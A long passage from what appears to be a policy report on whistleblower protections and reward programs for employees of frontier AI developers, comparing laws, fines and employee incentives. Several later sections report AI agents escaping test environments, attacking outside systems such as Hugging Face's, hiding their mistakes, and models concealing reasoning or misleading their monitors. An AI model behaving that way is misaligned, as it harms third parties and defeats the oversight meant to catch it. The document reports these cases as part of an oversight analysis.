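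| New York, Labor Law (the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027) | Employees, former employees and some contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A manager or a public body, usually the manager first | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees and sometimes punitive damages |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act (SB 315 takes effect in January 2027) | Employees | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public | A manager or a public body | Reinstatement, lost pay and limited further damages |
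| EU, AI Act and Whistleblower Directive (joint protection since August 2026) | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others with a work connection | A breach of the AI Act | The company, a national authority or the EU's AI Office, and in some emergencies the public | Depends on the member state, but the employer must justify a dismissal |
| Federal bill S. 1792 (not enacted) | Current and former employees, and independent contractors | A breach of federal law, a weakness that invites theft, or a poor response to a substantial and specific danger | A manager, a federal agency or Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

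None of the five pays an award.

California's law, SB 53, grew partly out of a study that Governor Gavin Newsom requested. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended clear protections for whistleblowers and a safe harbor for outside evaluators, to bring out information that developers do not publish. Newsom signed the bill three months later, after legislators had weakened it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and removed safeguards that critics had wanted. Earlier drafts also covered contractors and unpaid advisers.

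SB 53's final wording protects a safety tester but probably not an engineer who trained the model and knows that the test was too easy. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee, including the engineer, who reports a breach of law, such as a breach of SB 53. But to report a danger that breaks no rule, the engineer would have to rely on SB 53 and so would probably be unprotected.

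Even a safety tester must reasonably believe that the danger is catastrophic, which SB 53 defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), a commentary by two whistleblower lawyers, also criticizes the law for not expressly letting victims of retaliation recover their financial losses, as other California laws do.

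SB 53 has stronger rules for internal reporting. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must run an anonymous channel for its covered employees, give the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. The EU directive allows companies three months to give feedback. But a report made through SB 53's internal channel reaches the state only if the employee also writes to the attorney general.

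California's Office of Emergency Services runs a second reporting channel, where developers and members of the public can report serious accidents. *SB 53* exempts these reports and employees' disclosures from the state's public-records law, which makes it harder for a company to find out who reported it. An engineer outside the covered group can use the second channel but gets no special protection against dismissal for doing so. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymized information about employees' reports each year, which should give outsiders some idea of how many people use the law.

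### A lower bar in New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act leaves whistleblower protection to section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers employees who report danger as well as lawbreaking, even if the danger is not catastrophic. Illinois added similar wording to its general whistleblower law in January 2025. An engineer whose employer is doing something dangerous but legal therefore has better protection in New York than in San Francisco, although California passed the more specific AI law. Employees in New York must normally tell a supervisor and allow time for a correction before they go to a public body, but there are exceptions, including for imminent dangers.

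The RAISE Act and SB 315 will still help whistleblowers indirectly. They require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, so an employee who knows that a developer hid an incident will be able to cite a broken rule.

In Europe, the AI Act extended the Whistleblower Directive's protection to people who report breaches of the Act, starting August 2, 2026. The AI Office, which supervises the most capable models for the European Commission, had opened its online reporting tool in November 2025, so people could send tips for about eight months before that protection applied. The tool lets them stay anonymous and answer follow-up questions, so officials who do not understand a tip can ask its author to explain it.

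An engineer in California can use the European tool, but the directive usually will not help if an American employer then fires them. Unlike the American laws in the table, the directive protects people it covers who tell the public about an imminent danger, or who go public after the authorities have failed to act in time.

### The federal bill

Senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the U.S. Senate on May 15, 2025, and it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Twenty-two groups later wrote to the committee's chairman in support of the bill, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*.

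Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) considers this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027.

The bill's most important phrase is "substantial and specific danger." Federal employees have been able to report such dangers for decades, but private employees have no general federal right to do so. Sayidali and colleagues show why this matters with a recent accident. An OpenAI model undergoing cybersecurity tests used an unknown vulnerability to break out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this and warned the government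 might have had no violation to report. S. 1792 would require only a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger that the company was not handling properly, while under SB 53 a safety employee would have had to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could later go to federal court. They would have to show only that their report contributed to the retaliation. No employment contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

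Supporters of the bill have proposed many changes to it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed list in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They want Congress to pass the bill but fear that its wording would fail to protect some of the best witnesses. They object most strongly to the requirement that the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger. An employee would need grounds to believe both that the danger is real and that the response is inadequate. A company could hold two meetings, write a memo and argue in court that it had responded.

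This objection is persuasive, because the company's own specialists may disagree about whether a response is adequate. The requirement does give a company a chance to fix the problem before an outsider hears of it, but the bill already encourages that by protecting people who report to their managers.

The bill also leaves out most outside evaluators. Staff of an organization like METR are neither employees nor contractors of the developer they examine, and the developer often doesn't pay for the work. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone who receives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They point out that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Many came from people who worked for a private subsidiary instead of the listed parent, and Congress had to amend the law in 2010. Sayidali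 and colleagues also worry about unpaid academics and testers, whose access a company can cut off when it dislikes what they find.

Some other amendments would change how a case works. If an employer punished someone within 90 days of a report, the law would presume retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise, as California law now does. A court could keep the employee in the job while the case continued. The bill would expressly cover lost shares and an employer's withdrawal of visa sponsorship. It would also ban agreements that discourage reporting, as SEC Rule 21F-17 does, instead of only making them unenforceable. And it would protect employees who report violations of state AI laws, which matters because the states have written most of the country's specific rules for frontier developers.

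S. 1792 contains no fine for retaliation. Gitau and colleagues suggest a fine of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue per violation, which is up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue, and prison terms for individuals in serious cases. These penalties would deter retaliation far more than an order to pay one person's lost salary. The fine would go to the government, and the whistleblower would receive no share.

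In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin also proposes letting employees report that a company has ignored its own safety procedures. This would have covered complaints that OpenAI rushed its testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024. SB 53 partly covers such violations because it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but they can keep their more detailed procedures private.

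### The larger federal proposals

Congress's broader plans for AI have been inconsistent on whistleblowers. In June 2026 a bipartisan group circulated the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that combined many bills. Its whistleblower provisions covered the whole AI industry and gave employees rights they could not sign away. But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

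On July 23, members of the House introduced the draft's core as the FRONTIER Act and left out the whistleblower protections. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls the omission odd. The bill would create a confidential federal channel that any member of the public could use, but an employee who used it could still lose their job. As introduced, the bill would also have displaced state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Employees would have had fewer violations of state rules to report and would have gained no federal protection.

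Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, which now competes with the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff on December 3. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), none of the three would now override stronger state laws, so SB 53's protections would survive any of them. Neither that comparison nor the SAFE AI outline announcement by the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs mentions whistleblowers. These summaries may omit details, but employees do not seem central to any of the plans.

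A narrower bill might also protect AI staff. *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, 2026) announces a bill that would protect people who expose wrongdoing at companies overseen by the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Those companies would include most AI developers.

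### A danger that breaks no rule

An SEC-style award depends on a fine, so employees cannot earn an award by warning about a danger that breaks no law. In a June 2024 open letter, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind similarly wrote that ordinary whistleblower protection laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

The new state laws have changed this only partly. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws mostly punish a company for hiding something or breaking a promise. If a developer promises in its framework to test whether every model can help with biological weapons, and then skips the test, an employee can report a violation. An employee probably cannot do so at a developer that also skips the test but whose framework never mentions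 biological weapons, even though its model may be equally dangerous.

The EU's approach leaves a smaller gap. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever their own documents promise, so ignoring a serious danger may itself be a violation. The act also allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines could pay for awards, but the EU has chosen not to give whistleblowers a share.

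In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would do the most to close the gap, because it would let the government set safety standards and impose civil penalties on companies that violate them. Luskin observes that Congress usually creates awards only when it passes general standards for an industry. If Congress follows that pattern, an AI award program would be part of a law like the SAFE AI Act or come after it.

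### What a share of the fine would pay

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A single first fine at the maximum does not exceed the Dodd-Frank threshold, so it would pay the whistleblower nothing. A legislature could drop the threshold, but then the award would be only

10% × $1 million = $100,000 to 30% × $1 million = $300,000.

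The table applies the same percentages to larger fines. The last column assumes that one tip in ten succeeds, as in the earlier example of the engineer.

| Fine | Award at 10–30% | Expected value to the tipster |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, with the Dodd-Frank threshold | Nothing | Nothing |
| $1 million, without the threshold | $100,000–300,000 | $10,000–30,000 |
| $3 million, for a repeat violation in New York | $300,000–900,000 | $30,000–90,000 |
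| $150 million, or 3% of revenue at a company with $5 billion | $15–45 million | $1.5–4.5 million |
| $300 million, for defying a federal emergency order for 30 days | $30–90 million | $3–9 million |

The engineer's expected loss from retaliation was $1.2 million, so only the last two fines would outweigh it. The largest comes from the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which allowed penalties of $10 million a day for violating an order to suspend or restrict a dangerous model. That fine would rarely apply, since a company would have to receive such an order and then disobey it.

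Small awards would also attract few lawyers to screen and explain the tips. A lawyer who would receive a third of a $300,000 award, with a one-in-ten chance of winning it, has an expected fee of only $10,000.

Fines for several violations in one case can add up. If California's attorney general proved that a developer had made five separate false statements about its safety framework, the fines could reach $5 million and the award $1.5 million. But regulators often settle for less than the maximum, and a potential whistleblower cannot know how many violations a regulator will prove.

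### Raising the fines

Fines tied to revenue are the simplest way to fund awards large enough to matter to AI staff. They would also do more to deter violations, because a $1 million fine is trivial to a company that spends billions on a single data center. A legislature could adopt the existing European maximum.

Large fines also have drawbacks. A company facing a $150 million penalty would probably fight it for years, delaying the whistleblower's award. Bigger awards may also attract more false reports. An employee of the second developer in the biological-weapons example would still receive nothing, however large the fines were, because that company broke no rule.

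### Paying from a budget

An award that does not depend on a fine can go to someone who warns of a danger that breaks no law. The State Department's Rewards for Justice program has worked roughly this way since 1984, paying fixed sums from public money for information about terrorism.

Such an award could also be smaller and still persuade people to report, because more of the deserving tips would be paid. The engineer needed a possible award of $12 million when one tip in ten earned one. If half of tips earn an award, $2.4 million is enough. If a protection law also halves the expected loss to $600,000, the engineer needs only $1.2 million. A fund of $24 million a year could then pay 20 people.

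The agency would have to decide which warnings deserve an award. At the SEC, that decision rests largely on a court order or settlement. An AI agency that paid for warnings about dangers that break no law would have to judge them with its own limited technical expertise. An independent panel of specialists could help, although many qualified people have worked for the companies concerned or hope to.

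Money from a yearly budget is also less certain than money from a fund that Congress cannot easily redirect. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have created a new Under Secretary of Commerce to run the whole system, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* noted that it appropriated nothing for the job. A levy on large developers would be steadier than annual appropriations.

### Paying for the danger averted

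In theory, an award should reflect how much harm the warning prevented. If a tip lowers the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent, it saves $10 million on average, and an award of 10 to 30 percent of that would be $1 million to $3 million. Such an award would give employees a reason to report early, whereas a share of a fine is usually larger once the damage has grown.

Nobody can measure such a small change in probability, though. One specialist might think the tip lowered the risk by ten percentage points and another by a tenth of a point, and the award would vary from $30 million to $100,000 depending on whom the agency believed and which percentage it chose. Because the disaster did not happen, no evidence would show which specialist was right. Tipsters would have a reason to exaggerate the danger, and companies would reply that they had been about to fix the problem.

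A fixed award for each kind of incident would be more practical, because officials would not need to estimate how many lives a report had saved. The July FRONTIER Act listed several incidents that developers would have to report even if nobody came to harm, such as unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and loss of control of a model. An agency could pay a set amount to the first person who revealed such an incident that the company had concealed. Officials would need to establish that the incident happened and that the company had not reported it, which they may be able to do from computer logs.

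This method would miss dangers that depend on judgment, such as a test that was too easy. Protection may be the most a law can usefully offer employees who report them, until officials can tell a good test from a bad one.

### When investors are the victims

The SEC's existing program could already pay AI employees in some cases, because securities law punishes companies that mislead investors about anything important, including safety. Suppose a developer tells investors that it completes its safety tests before its own staff use a new model, and an employee knows it has ignored this rule for months. If the SEC collected $50 million in sanctions, the employee could receive between $5 million and $15 million. The SEC would have to show that the statement was false and mattered to investors, but not that the model was dangerous, which suits an agency with many lawyers and accountants and few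 AI specialists.

The law against securities fraud applies to private companies too. In 2025 the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a shopping-app start-up, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that workers were processing by hand. But some cases fall well below the threshold for an award, such as those of two investment advisers that exaggerated their use of AI and paid a combined $400,000 in 2024.

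This route is becoming more important as AI developers file to go public. A company that does so must publish detailed statements about its business and risks, which employees can compare with what they see at work. Its employees also gain Sarbanes-Oxley protection for reporting suspected securities fraud to a manager.

However, securities law protects investors from being misled, so it does little for the public if investors know the truth. A developer that warns investors that its models could cause a catastrophe has not misled them about that risk. Vague assurances, such as a statement that the company takes safety seriously, are also unlikely to support a case.

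An employee could also sue under the False Claims Act if a developer falsely certified that it had met the safety requirements in a federal contract. In a similar case involving cybersecurity, Pennsylvania State University agreed in 2024 to pay $1.25 million over allegations that it had not met security requirements in federal contracts, and the former official who brought the case received $250,000. The dispute concerned what the university had promised, and the government did not have to show that anyone had stolen data.

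### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

The best-known attempt to use the SEC against an AI developer concerned employment contracts. In July 2024, whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, about the agreements that OpenAI had its employees sign. Senator Grassley's office obtained the letter. In Luskin's summary, the whistleblowers alleged that the agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required employees to get the company's approval before disclosing information to federal authorities, and made them give up any whistleblower award.

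If the allegations were accurate, the agreements probably violated Rule 21F-17. The SEC was well placed to assess the complaint because its lawyers could compare the contracts with the rule without knowing anything about AI.

OpenAI said it had corrected the agreements. The SEC does not seem to have taken enforcement action over them, although it does not usually confirm or deny investigations. The complaint and the publicity around it may therefore have helped every employee who had signed, without producing the fine that an award requires.

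A fine could have been large enough to fund an award. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of cases under Rule 21F-17 in fiscal 2024, and that one ended with an $18 million penalty. A tipster's share would be between $1.8 million and $5.4 million. Many other penalties under the rule have been too small for any award, including the $130,000 KBR paid in the first case.

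An agreement could let employees talk to the SEC, forbid them to warn an AI regulator, and still comply with the rule. Critics of S. 1792 therefore want Congress to write an equivalent rule for AI.

### Rewards for reporting smuggled chips

Export controls are the part of AI policy best suited to a conventional award. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the rules by sending chips through companies in other countries. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about it, according to Hashim and colleagues.

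Smuggling is plainly illegal, and the Commerce Department can fine a violator up to twice the value of a transaction. Smuggling $100 million worth of chips could bring a $200 million penalty, and at Dodd-Frank percentages the award would be $20 million to $60 million. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay an even larger fine, $300 million, over sales to the Chinese company Huawei. A small smuggling company might have no money left to pay a fine, but a large supplier that ignored signs of smuggling would have the money.

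S. 1473 would create a whistleblower incentive program for export violations and protect the people who report them. It has advanced further than S. 1792, which has stayed in committee. Senators took up an amendment to S. 1473 on the Senate floor in 2026, according to the Congressional Record.

Officials would need relatively little AI expertise to use these tips. A warehouse clerk can photograph serial numbers, an accountant can supply the true customer's name, and a technician can report that a data center's racks are empty. Investigators can check each tip against shipping records or by visiting the building. These workers are also less likely to be millionaires than engineers at a frontier developer, so an award of a given size should persuade more of them to report.

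## Whether AI employees would report, and whether they know enough

A researcher who reports a problem at a frontier AI developer may risk millions of dollars in shares, the right to stay in the country and many friendships, whereas a warehouse clerk who reports smuggled chips risks an ordinary job. The researcher may also be unsure whether what they have seen is dangerous. There are no good figures yet on how many AI employees would report anyway. AIWI, a nonprofit that advises AI whistleblowers, has worked with Coventry University to develop a survey of employees at the leading companies and plans to publish a report. For now, the evidence comes from whistleblowers in other industries and from AI employees who have already spoken out.

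### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. The researchers typically spent an hour and a half to three hours on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the employer and the motives. They marked a question as unclear when the sources did not settle it, so many of their results are ranges.

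| What Beri and Baker found | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| The whistleblower had a moral motive, alone or with others | At least 87% |
| A grudge played a part | At least 33% |
| Money played a part | 27% |
| Somebody retaliated | 57–67% |
| The whistleblower's career suffered | 43–57% |
| The whistleblower doubted that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |
| The first report went outside the organization | 50% |
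| The last report went outside the organization | At least 83% |

Only four of the 30 people used a procedure that could have paid them, so although money looks unimportant in these cases, we can learn little from them about how others would respond to an award. Motives are also hard to judge from the outside. Beri and Baker identify one person, Harry Markopolos, whose only motive may have been money, yet he had no prospect of an SEC award for reporting Madoff.

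A bigger problem is that the sample contains only people whose reports succeeded, and mostly famous ones. Suppose that 1,000 employees know about serious wrongdoing. A fifth of them feel a strong moral duty to act, and 13 percent of that group report it, which makes 26 people. Of the other 800, half of 1 percent report it, which makes four. Then 26 of the 30 whistleblowers, or 87 percent, have a strong moral motive, the same share as in the sample, even though 80 percent of the witnesses have no such motive and 97 percent say nothing. The finding is good evidence that conscience moves the people who report, but it does not show that most people who see wrongdoing feel strongly enough to report it.

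Fame probably distorts the retaliation figure too. An employee whose manager thanks them and fixes the problem rarely becomes a notable whistleblower, so the risk from an average report may be well below 57 percent. But few employees know the average risk, and the cases they do know are the famous ones, which now include several from the AI industry.

### AI employees who have spoken

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, put more money at risk than most people on those lists. Sayidali and colleagues recount that he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, even though this endangered nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the dispute. Kokotajlo later told Fortune (2024) that employees who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI had felt a "chilling effect," and that the company's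 communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what they could publish.

In June 2024 he and 12 others signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the open letter that described the gap in ordinary whistleblower laws. Eleven of the signers worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Six of the 13, including all the current OpenAI employees among them, withheld their names. The signers asked companies to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body with relevant expertise, and to tolerate public disclosures until they had done so. OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by members of its board, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

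More employees have spoken up in 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." He had spent three years at the two companies working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. In November, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic talked to Axios. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some feared executives would put profit first.

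Some AI employees are willing to criticize their employers. But the people who did so alone and under their own names, such as Kokotajlo and Coxon, had usually resigned first. Those who still worked for the companies mostly spoke anonymously or signed alongside hundreds of colleagues. A supervisor would particularly want to hear from a current employee with a specific concern, who has no large group of co-signers and no new job lined up.

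### OpenAI's three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around October 1, 2026, two days after it signed the White House Accord, which promised outside auditors. The company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

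Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their version in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety committees. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and he said elsewhere that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep AI reasoning readable by humans. He said that senior people supported the work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email in an executive's account, which she could still reach because IT had not removed her access. She reported the mistake within minutes. All three denied leaking to the press.

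Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell which account is right. The company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). A company has good reason to worry about that, because research secrets can reach a competitor through a safety group as easily as through anyone else. But the vanished messages cannot establish whether the researchers leaked anything. Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on October 29 to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal.

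There is similar doubt about an earlier case. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost no one in her position could prove retaliation.

For the employees who remain, the company's actual reasons for the dismissals matter less than what they believe those reasons were. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if normal conduct one month could be grounds for dismissal the next, everyone at OpenAI would have to guess what was allowed. They asked the company to write down how staff may work with outside safety groups. That request deserves an answer even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, because an on-site evaluator learns little from people who are afraid to talk to it. California's SB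 53 does not help much here because it does not cover reports to a private evaluator.

### Why so many go to the public

Most of these people went to a journalist, a social network or a council hearing with information they might have given a regulator. One reason is that telling the company had not worked. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that, months before OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' systems, two employees emailed executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said no new security measures followed. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

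Other employees do not try the internal channel. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, describes interviews in which many insiders did not know, understand or trust their company's system. One was uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination," and such consequences would be very hard to prove in court. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* noted in December 2025 that OpenAI's channel ran through its legal team, which would defend the company if the employee sued.

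A second reason is that the authorities can do little with such a warning. Coxon complained about the direction of the whole industry. No rule forbids a company to gamble in the way he described, so an enforcement lawyer would have had nothing to charge. Legislators can write new rules, and publicity reaches them quickly, whereas an SEC tipster usually waits years for any visible result. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that Coxon's letter received more than 100 million views within days, and credits it with bringing three senators with opposing views on AI behind the same legislation.

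Publicity can also protect the person who speaks. Kokotajlo had weak legal rights, and it was press coverage that made OpenAI retreat.

The public record exaggerates this preference, though, because an engineer who wrote privately to California's attorney general this year would not appear in any news story. The first sign of such reports will be the anonymized information that the attorney general must publish starting in 2027.

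Going public has a drawback for a supervisor that lacks expertise, because the technical detail tends to get lost. Officials can learn from a public warning that something may be wrong at a company, but they rarely learn which test result to ask for. Platformer criticized the 2024 letter for alleging recklessness without offering many specifics. The signers could reasonably answer that confidentiality agreements, the subject of the letter, kept them from giving any. People also often dismiss such warnings "as hype when they come from industry," according to Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024, as quoted in Fortune (2024).

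A New York City bill sponsored by Julie Menin, the City Council's speaker, would give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies a share of any fines recovered. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Menin had invited Coxon to testify as the council considered the bill. The bill would not have rewarded Coxon for a warning about lawful conduct.

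### What an award would have to be worth

Money could matter more to employees who have seen a clear violation and feel less strongly about it than Coxon did. Consider one who has $2 million at stake, roughly as Kokotajlo had, and who puts the chance of retaliation at 30 percent, half the figure in the earlier example. If one tip in ten earns an award, an employee who feels no moral pull will report only for an award above

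(30% × $2 million) / 10% = $6 million.

Even at the maximum share of 30 percent, the authorities would have to collect at least $20 million, and at 10 percent, $60 million. The next table shows the same calculation for employees with more or less to lose.

| What the employee could lose | Expected loss | Award needed | Smallest sum the authorities must collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $150,000 | $1.5 million | $5 million |
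| $2 million | $600,000 | $6 million | $20 million |
| $10 million | $3 million | $30 million | $100 million |
| $50 million | $15 million | $150 million | $500 million |

The last row is more plausible than it looks. Beri and Baker cite a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A first fine under the California or New York law would be too small even for the first row.

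Conscience can greatly reduce the award needed. If doing the right thing is worth $500,000 to the employee with $2 million at stake, an award of $1 million is enough, and about $3.3 million in fines could fund it. Fear of retaliation increases the award needed. Leaving conscience aside, if the OpenAI dismissals led the same employee to expect retaliation with a probability of 60 percent instead of 30, the award would have to rise from $6 million to $12 million.

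The way AI companies pay their staff adds to the fear. Sayidali and colleagues explain that employees of a private company can often sell their shares only in sales the company organizes. A manager can therefore threaten wealth an employee earned years ago. This threat should weaken when a developer lists its shares, as Anthropic has now done, because employees can eventually sell what they own on the open market. They would still risk the shares they had not yet earned.

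### Small teams, visas and loyalty

Anonymity lowers the chance of retaliation only if the company cannot work out who reported. Suppose five people know a test result and one of them has already complained to a manager. If the company thinks that person is ten times as likely as each of the others to report outside the company, it will estimate a 10/14 chance, or about 71 percent, that they were the source. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample reported internally first, so many would be in the same position as the employee who complained.

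A lawyer can keep the employee's name off the form, but the company may still work out who reported because the team is so small. The supervisor can do more to hide the source by asking for that result as part of a broader request, as in the bond-model example. It can also help if several of the five report together, since a company would find it harder to fire a whole team whose work it needs.

Foreign employees also have to worry about their visas. A specialist on an H-1B, the most common American visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. An award that arrives four years later does not help the specialist stay. Beri and Baker suggest using S visas for foreign whistleblowers, but the United States reserves these for people who help with criminal or terrorism cases and issues at most 250 a year. An engineer who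 reported a dangerous but legal experiment would not qualify. A temporary work permit that began when the employee filed a credible report would help more, although officials would have to judge credibility within weeks.

Loyalty is harder to change with a law. Many people join AI companies because they believe in the companies' stated missions. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had been "much more than a job" and that its mission was central to their lives. Even after being dismissed, they addressed their letter to the company's committees and urged former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to that mission.

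Such loyalty can lead people to speak when they think the company has strayed, as it did here, but it can also keep them quiet. An employee who believes that their company is more careful than its rivals may fear that a scandal would let a less careful one take the lead. Money does little to ease this fear. A rule that applied equally to every developer would do more, because reporting a breach would be less likely to help the least careful company.

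### What an insider can tell a supervisor

Employees who do report can have valuable information. They may know that a team skipped a test, that a manager left a bad result out of a report, or that the company told nobody about an incident. They can explain any of these without a theory of how AI models work.

In a series of incidents in 2026, some of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) left their test environments and attacked outside organizations without being told to. The New York Times counted more than a dozen cases of troubling behavior, including some in which agents hid their own mistakes. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), a commentary by three supporters of whistleblowers, says that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach only after Hugging Face had announced it. At least one other incident stayed secret for weeks,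 until outside investigators found it. Altman conceded that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked.

In the second incident, people at OpenAI evidently knew something for weeks that the public and the authorities did not. Any of them could have ended the delay with one message giving a date and the name of the organization attacked, and an official could have checked it by calling that organization.

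The two employees who emailed executives knew that nobody was watching the tests properly, which was enough to justify an inspection, even though they apparently did not predict which systems the agents would attack. Congress could have used the same information. According to Constantin, OpenAI did not mention the employees' warnings when it replied on August 31 to an earlier letter from Representative Greg Casar. The House Democrats' October letter cited The New York Times for the warnings.

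### What insiders do not know

OpenAI staff did not see other parts of the same episode. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws. Employees could have reported the signs they saw but did not act on, but not the ones they missed. The New York Times also reported that models at Google, Meta and Anthropic had left their test environments and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge. The victim of such an attack may well find out before any employee does.

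Timing also limits what a tip can do. In October, OpenAI tested its new monitoring system on records from before the Hugging Face breach and found that it would have raised an alarm more than 30 hours ahead. An employee who had noticed the same signs would have had about a day to get someone to act. After missing Madoff's fraud, the SEC's examination office gave itself 30 days just to vet a tip. To respond to a danger that develops this quickly, an official with the power to halt a test would need to be on call, and the person best placed to stop it would still be inside the company.

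Insiders can also be wrong about what a model can do. Mills reported that the recent advances at OpenAI and Anthropic shocked the companies' own researchers. If the people who trained a model did not foresee its abilities, an agency should not expect a tip to describe them accurately. Mills's sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models much smarter than humans would "be able to trick us successfully." An employee who reads a model's written reasoning, finds nothing alarming and tells a supervisor so may be sincere but mistaken.

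The people who spoke to Axios also disagreed with each other. Some thought researchers could solve the problem of controlling these models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. An agency could not settle the matter by counting opinions, because colleagues' views are not independent and people who contact a journalist are probably more worried than those who don't. METR found a similar spread of views when it asked Anthropic's staff how much AI was speeding up their research.

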